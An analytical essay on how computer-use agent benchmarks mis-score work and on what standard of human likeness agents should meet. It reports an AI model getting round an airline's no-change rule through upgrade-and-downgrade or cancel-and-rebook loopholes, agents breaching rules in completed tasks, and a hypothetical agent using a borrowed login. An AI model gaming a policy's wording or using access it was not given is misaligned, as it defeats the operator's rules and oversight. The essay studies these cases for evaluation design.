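A check of the file alone accepts the borrowed login. It can also reject good work, which is easier to count because reviewers can replay the failed runs. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) replayed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong (*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*). In 16 runs, the agent had done the task and the checker rejected it. In another seven, the task was impossible as supplied.

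| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Good work rejected | Broken task | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations but was still scored as a failure. One OSWorld task required the agent to display the battery percentage on a machine that had no battery data. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where some encountered search engines that didn't work or tests designed to block bots.

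The 15.3% is a rough figure. Two AI models labelled every run, and two groups of people labelled 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. The share of wrong verdicts among these 104 runs was 7.7% according to one of the models and 20.2% according to one of the groups. Dong and colleagues reviewed no runs that had passed, so the audit does not show how often agents pass when they shouldn't.

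Marking correct solutions as failures distorts comparisons more as agents improve. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's tasks are broken or have a checker that rejects every correct solution. Those tasks account for one in eight failures of an agent that scores 60%, one in four at 80%, and half at 90%. Leading agents now score above 80% on the original OSWorld, so a gap of two or three points between them may be due to checker errors.

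Other audits also found errors in checkers. *VeriCUA* (2026) presents a system that verifies an agent's work by exploring the environment after a run. The system passed 28 runs that OSWorld's official checker had failed, but the official checker was wrong about roughly 18 of them. *ProbeAgent* (2026) reports a manual review of 20 test environments, six of which had a wrong expected answer or an unclear output format. Some checkers required exact spacing that the instruction never mentioned. Yet 95% of the 940 failures recorded in the same work were substantive, so a benchmark can have many flawed checkers even when most of the failures it records are real.

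XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how a team of roughly ten people spent about two months trying to fix more than 300 reported problems with the OSWorld benchmark. Some checkers had rejected spreadsheet formulas that were written differently from the expected ones but gave the same values. Another task required the agent to double-space two paragraphs with an empty line between them, and its checker did not allow for both ways of treating that line. The instruction "Fill all blank cells" was also a problem because it could mean every empty cell or only those in a certain range, an ambiguity that naming the range B1:E30 removes.

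XLANG Lab sometimes made the checker accept more solutions and sometimes narrowed the instruction, for example by adding that the agent must use only the built-in features of the image editor GIMP. Narrowing the instruction changes the task. An agent that edits the picture with a Python script no longer completes the task, even if the picture is identical, and a checker that examines only the picture can't detect this. Dong and colleagues recommend that a checker test exactly what the instruction states. If the instruction limits the method, the benchmark's developers need evidence of the method as well as the result.

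An AI judge can look at that evidence, but its verdicts need checking too. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) found that AI models disagree significantly when they audit computer-use agents. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, removing the screenshots changed 12 verdicts by one model and 13 by the other. The number of wrongly rejected runs detected fell from 14 to 8 for one model and from 10 to 6 for the other. A company that keeps only a run's text log will therefore find it harder to discover that its checker was wrong.

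### Comparing the agent with a recording

A recording shows one way of doing a task. Suppose twenty employees fill in the blank cells of a spreadsheet, twelve with a formula and eight by retyping the values. A checker built from a recording of one of the twelve would fail the other eight, even though all twenty filled in the blanks.

A looser comparison counts steps without requiring the same ones. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, worked out a short human route for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks, often from the forum answer on which the task was based. Outside operating-system tasks, they left out scripts unless the source used one, because they thought a typical user would not write them. Their score for $N$ tasks is

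$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,\frac{h_i}{a_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if the agent completed task $i$ and 0 otherwise, $h_i$ is the number of steps in the human route, and $a_i$ is the number the agent took. A stricter version counts several human actions as one step if a person needs to look at the screen only once to do them all, such as clicking a cell, typing a formula and filling the column.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Weighted by steps | Stricter version |
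|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 42.5% | 23.7% | 14.3% |
| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 | 41.4% | 28.2% | 17.4% |

UI-TARS-1.5 completed slightly more tasks, but Agent S2 wasted fewer steps. Leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. These agents date from early 2025 and completed about half as many tasks as the best systems do now, so the exact ratios are probably out of date.

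Extra steps slow an agent down. One agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which Abhyankar and colleagues estimate a typical user could do in under 30 seconds. The agent spends most of its time calling large models to plan and to review its last action, and each unnecessary click adds more of these calls.

The step count gives strange results as a measure of correct behaviour, though. Suppose the human route for the spreadsheet takes 12 actions. An agent that retypes values in 40 actions scores 0.30, while one that borrows a login in three actions and then follows the human route scores 0.80. Following the human route exactly scores 1.0, but asking the file's owner for permission first would lower that to 0.92. A script that takes three actions scores 4.0. Abhyankar and colleagues describe the score as running from 0 to 1, which holds only if no agent finds a route shorter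 than the human one.

### Checking the result together with rules

Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, count a task as correct only if the agent finishes it without breaking any rule. They call this completion under policy:

$$\text{CuP} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t\,\mathbf{1}\left[V_t = 0\right]$$

$C_t$ is 1 if the agent completed task $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $V_t$ is the number of rules it broke while doing the task. The last factor is 1 if the agent broke no rules and 0 otherwise. The benchmark has 375 tasks in three web applications, which are used for programming, running an online shop and managing customers. The agent might have to ask before deleting a record, stay out of the financial reports or avoid inventing missing details. If rules conflict, the organisation's take priority over the user's, which take priority over the task instruction.

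Levy and colleagues tested three openly available agents, all running on GPT-4o:

| Agent | Completed | Completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | about 34% | 20% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% |
| Average | 24.3% | 15.0% |

About 38% of the tasks that the agents finished therefore involved at least one breach. WebVoyager seldom got far enough into a task for the rules to apply, so its small gap doesn't show that it was the most careful agent. A company needs both columns because an agent can avoid breaking rules by doing nothing.

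More rules made success less likely. Completion within the rules fell from 18.2% on tasks with a single active rule to 7.1% on those with five or more, while raw completion hardly changed. One reason is simple arithmetic. The hardest group of tasks averaged 18.6 rules each. If an agent kept each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would keep all of them in about 39% of tasks:

$$0.95^{18.6} \approx 0.39$$

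These agents are old, and current ones would surely complete more tasks. The method is still useful because it would expose the borrowed login, which checking the file would miss. But it can catch only breaches that somebody wrote a rule for, and it gives a single trivial breach the same score, zero, as deleting the customer database.

How a checker tests a rule also affects what counts as correct. When a rule requires consent, Levy and colleagues check whether the agent asked for it by comparing its message with a template, allowing for some differences in wording. An agent that asked clearly but in very different words could fail. The test also can't show whether the agent accepts a refusal, because the simulated user approves automatically so that the run can continue.

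Stopping has to count as correct when a task is impossible within the rules, as it does in OSWorld and in Anthropic's tests with blocked tasks. Otherwise, training on the benchmark would reward workarounds.

### The ticket that could not be changed

Checkers and rules are hardest to apply when the agent obeys the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. Claude Opus 4.5 did this in τ²-bench, the customer-service test mentioned earlier, in which the agent works for an airline. The airline's policy prohibited changes to basic economy flights, but it allowed passengers to change cabin class, and those in a higher class could change their flights. Claude used the cabin change to get around the prohibition.

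When a customer needed a different flight, Opus 4.5 sometimes upgraded the ticket and then changed the flight. In some versions of the plan, it moved the customer back to the cheaper class afterwards. It also found that it could cancel the booking and make a new one, reasoning that this wasn't a "modification". Anthropic links this behaviour to apparent empathy for customers in trouble, such as someone rescheduling after a death in the family. The benchmark required the agent to refuse, so it marked these runs wrong.

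In its launch post, quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic praised the upgrade as creative problem solving but accepted that in other contexts a clever way around a restriction could be reward hacking. The more reserved system card calls the model helpful but also describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions.

Mowshowitz thinks the model's behaviour was acceptable unless someone had told it to follow the spirit of the rules. He would expect a human representative to do the same, and human staff have done so for him. If the airline dislikes the result, he argues, it should change the rule. He reports that Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 gave answers that favoured the airline when people put the case to them.

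The airline also has a reasonable argument. Basic economy is cheaper partly because the passenger gives up the right to change flights. The agent works for the airline and should be able to infer why the rule exists. On this reading, the agent gave away a right that the airline had chosen to sell.

The two versions of the upgrade deserve different verdicts. A customer who pays for the higher class and stays in it has bought a ticket that permits changes, so the airline seems to have lost nothing. A customer who upgrades, changes the flight and then downgrades ends up with a changed basic economy ticket, which the policy was meant to prevent. A checker that expects a refusal and looks only at the final booking would mark both as failures.

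Comparing the model with people doesn't settle whether it acted correctly, because some human agents offer this help and others refuse, and a recording of either would be genuine. The behaviour ended when the policy's wording made its purpose clear. Anthropic therefore advises companies to write down the outcome they want to prevent as well as the method. The model's response suggests that it was not set on defeating the airline, but doesn't show who was right under the original wording.

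The choice of verdict affected the benchmark. Anthropic prepared a corrected version of the airline tasks that dealt with the loopholes and several other grading problems:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 seemed to perform equally well on the original tasks, but Opus 4.5 was ten points ahead on the corrected ones. The loopholes explain only part of the change, since Anthropic corrected other faults at the same time. Even so, Anthropic advises against using the original tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow policy.

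### When likeness is the task

Which of these standards is right can depend on the agent's purpose. In the airline test, an AI model, Claude Opus 4.1, played the customers, and a simulated customer's whole job is to act like a person. In the telecom part of the benchmark, Anthropic had to add instructions to keep the simulated user from ending conversations incorrectly. Without those instructions, the service agent could have failed because its customer behaved in a way no real customer would.

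Usability testing needs the same kind of likeness to human behaviour. Suppose a software company wants to know whether people can find a new fill-down button, and four in ten real users would miss it. The company needs an agent that misses the button about as often as people do, and for the same reasons. An agent that finds it 98% of the time does the task well but badly overestimates how many users will find it. An agent that calls the command directly can't test this at all, because it never looks for the button.

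Predicting people's actions one at a time is difficult. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu et al., 2025) tested models on records of real online shopping. Models given only instructions reproduced the shopper's next action about 12% of the time, and a small model trained further on such records reached about 17%. Newer models may well do better, but at that accuracy a simulated shopper soon departs from what the real one did.

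A high score on this measure would not be enough either. Return to the screen where twelve employees open Paste Special and eight begin retyping. A model that always predicts Paste Special is right 60% of the time, but it simulates a workforce in which nobody retypes. A model that reproduces the 60:40 mixture matches a randomly chosen employee less often:

$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$$

The second model is better for a company testing its software on simulated users. The company should therefore check whether single actions match and also compare how often real and simulated users, as groups, take each route.

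Training partners also need to act like people. A chess player preparing for opponents of a certain strength needs to practise against the mistakes those opponents make. The Maia networks reproduce these mistakes better than a weakened Stockfish. A driver training in a simulator needs other cars to brake and give way as people do, because habits learned among perfectly coordinated cars could be dangerous on a real road.

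When an agent simulates people, restraint that would otherwise be good can be a fault. If a company wants to find out how staff would respond to a locked file, a simulated employee who never borrows a password would make the company's security look better than it is. Such an agent should reproduce people's bad habits, in a closed test system where no real account is at risk.

### When the result or the route is the task

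Someone who asks an office agent to fill B1:E30 usually wants the values and has little interest in how the cursor moved. The right test is whether the agent produced the correct result within the task's constraints. The constraints need their own check because capable agents often neglect them. *OSWorld2.0* attributes many failures on long tasks to agents that lost track of constraints or guessed when they should have asked the user, and relatively few to trouble with clicking or code. Epoch AI's review, *OSWorld*, also found that success often depends on how an agent interprets an ambiguous instruction. Asking a question should therefore count in the agent's favour, at least when a wrong guess would cause serious problems.

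When an agent is teaching, the learner wants to see the steps as well as the result. A trainee who asks how to fill the blanks learns nothing from a script that finishes before she can read it. The agent should choose steps that she can repeat with the programs she has, and show them slowly enough to follow. Those need not be the most common steps, since a good teacher would show the formula trick even if most employees retype the values.

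The method also matters in audited work, because a reviewer has to be able to repeat the calculation and decide whether each step was valid. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analyses in which the evidence sometimes rules out the next step. Experts examined 32 cases in which an agent took that step anyway. In 17, the final report drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended a disqualified action. In the other 15, the agent left out the invalid figure or used a substitute that the experts accepted.

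Someone who reads only the reports would find nothing wrong with those 15, while someone who checks only the route would fail all 32. The first judgement may be good enough for a manager who acts on the report. An auditor would still want to know about the invalid calculation, because the same agent might put the figure into its next report. Neither reader needs the agent to work as a person would, as long as a person can follow what it did.

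The purposes therefore call for different kinds of likeness:

| Purpose | Manner | Route | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Human, if the study measures timing | Human, including mistakes | Whatever real users show |
| Training partners | Human, where the learner reacts to it | Human, at the chosen level of skill | Whatever real opponents or drivers show |
| Office automation | Unimportant | Free within the limits | Required |
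| Teaching | Slow enough to follow | One the learner can repeat | Required |
| Audited work | Unimportant | One a reviewer can check | Required |

One agent may serve two purposes on the same day. An accountant might let it fill in a draft by any permitted method, then need a documented method for the final accounts. The person giving the instruction has to say which they want, because the file looks the same in both cases.

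### What developers have written down

In the general rules they publish for their models, AI developers rarely tell an agent to copy what people do. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*), and it requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*).

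Anthropic relies more on judgement. Its January 2026 constitution for Claude suggests that the model consider what a conscientious, ethical and capable professional would do in its place, then adjust for the ways it differs from a person. Anthropic would also rather the model report that it can't do a task as specified than bypass a safeguard.

OpenAI puts more weight on who gave an instruction. Its Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the developer who built the product, then the user's requests. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI also tells agents to stay within an agreed scope and limit side effects.

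All three would rule out using the borrowed password. Under Microsoft's draft, the agent should fail the task. A conscientious professional would ask for access. Under the Model Spec, using the password would exceed the scope the user had agreed to, and the user can't permit the agent to use a colleague's account anyway.

The undocumented command is a harder case. Microsoft's rule about workarounds helps only if an existing rule covers the command. The professional in Anthropic's test might try the command on a copy of the file, or ask someone who knows the program. Under OpenAI's approach, the agent considers whether the user would accept the possible side effects, which the agent may not know. All three approaches could lead the agent to ask the user the same question, but only Anthropic's and OpenAI's give it a reason to ask when no rule covers the command.

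The three approaches could also disagree about the airline ticket. Microsoft's rule depends on whether "the rules" include the airline's purpose. Under OpenAI's ranking, the airline's policy outranks the customer's request, so the agent should try to work out what the airline meant. Anthropic's test depends on which professional you imagine. Mowshowitz has met representatives who would find the customer a workaround, but many airlines would consider a representative conscientious for refusing.

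These comparisons show what the texts imply but are not evidence of how the models behave, so a company still has to test its agent.

### Whether cutting corners is human

The essay *Less human AI agents, please* objects to human-like agents on the grounds that cutting corners is human, so an agent that works around a restriction is already behaving too much like a person. This objection has considerable merit. Employees borrow passwords, skip the shared log and tell a manager that a job is done when it is nearly done, and an agent trained to match them would do the same.

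The objection defeats the standard of doing whatever people do, but not the standard of doing what people would endorse. The employee who borrowed a password may well agree that she shouldn't have, and the colleague who owns the account is even more likely to agree. Anthropic's conscientious professional is a standard of the second kind. It is modelled on people at their best, and no company has recordings that show only such behaviour.

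Although endorsement is a stricter standard than imitation about the password, it can also allow things that people never do. Nobody in the twenty recordings filled the column by running a tested script on a backup copy, but most of the employees would probably accept this method once someone explained it.

Recordings don't include this information. A login with a borrowed password looks like any other login, and a careful check before saving looks like hesitation. A developer can add the missing judgements by asking people about particular steps. Reviewing all 1,000 steps in twenty 50-step recordings would be tedious, but most are ordinary clicks, and a program could pick out the few in which somebody changed accounts, opened another person's file or dismissed a warning.

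The answers will depend on whom the developer asks. An employee may defend borrowing the password because the work was urgent. The colleague whose name now appears in the file's history may disagree, and the company's security staff almost certainly will. In the airline case, the customer, the airline and an outside commentator could all sincerely give different answers. Because the label "acceptable" doesn't show this disagreement, it should also record who gave the answer and whether that person had the authority to permit the step.
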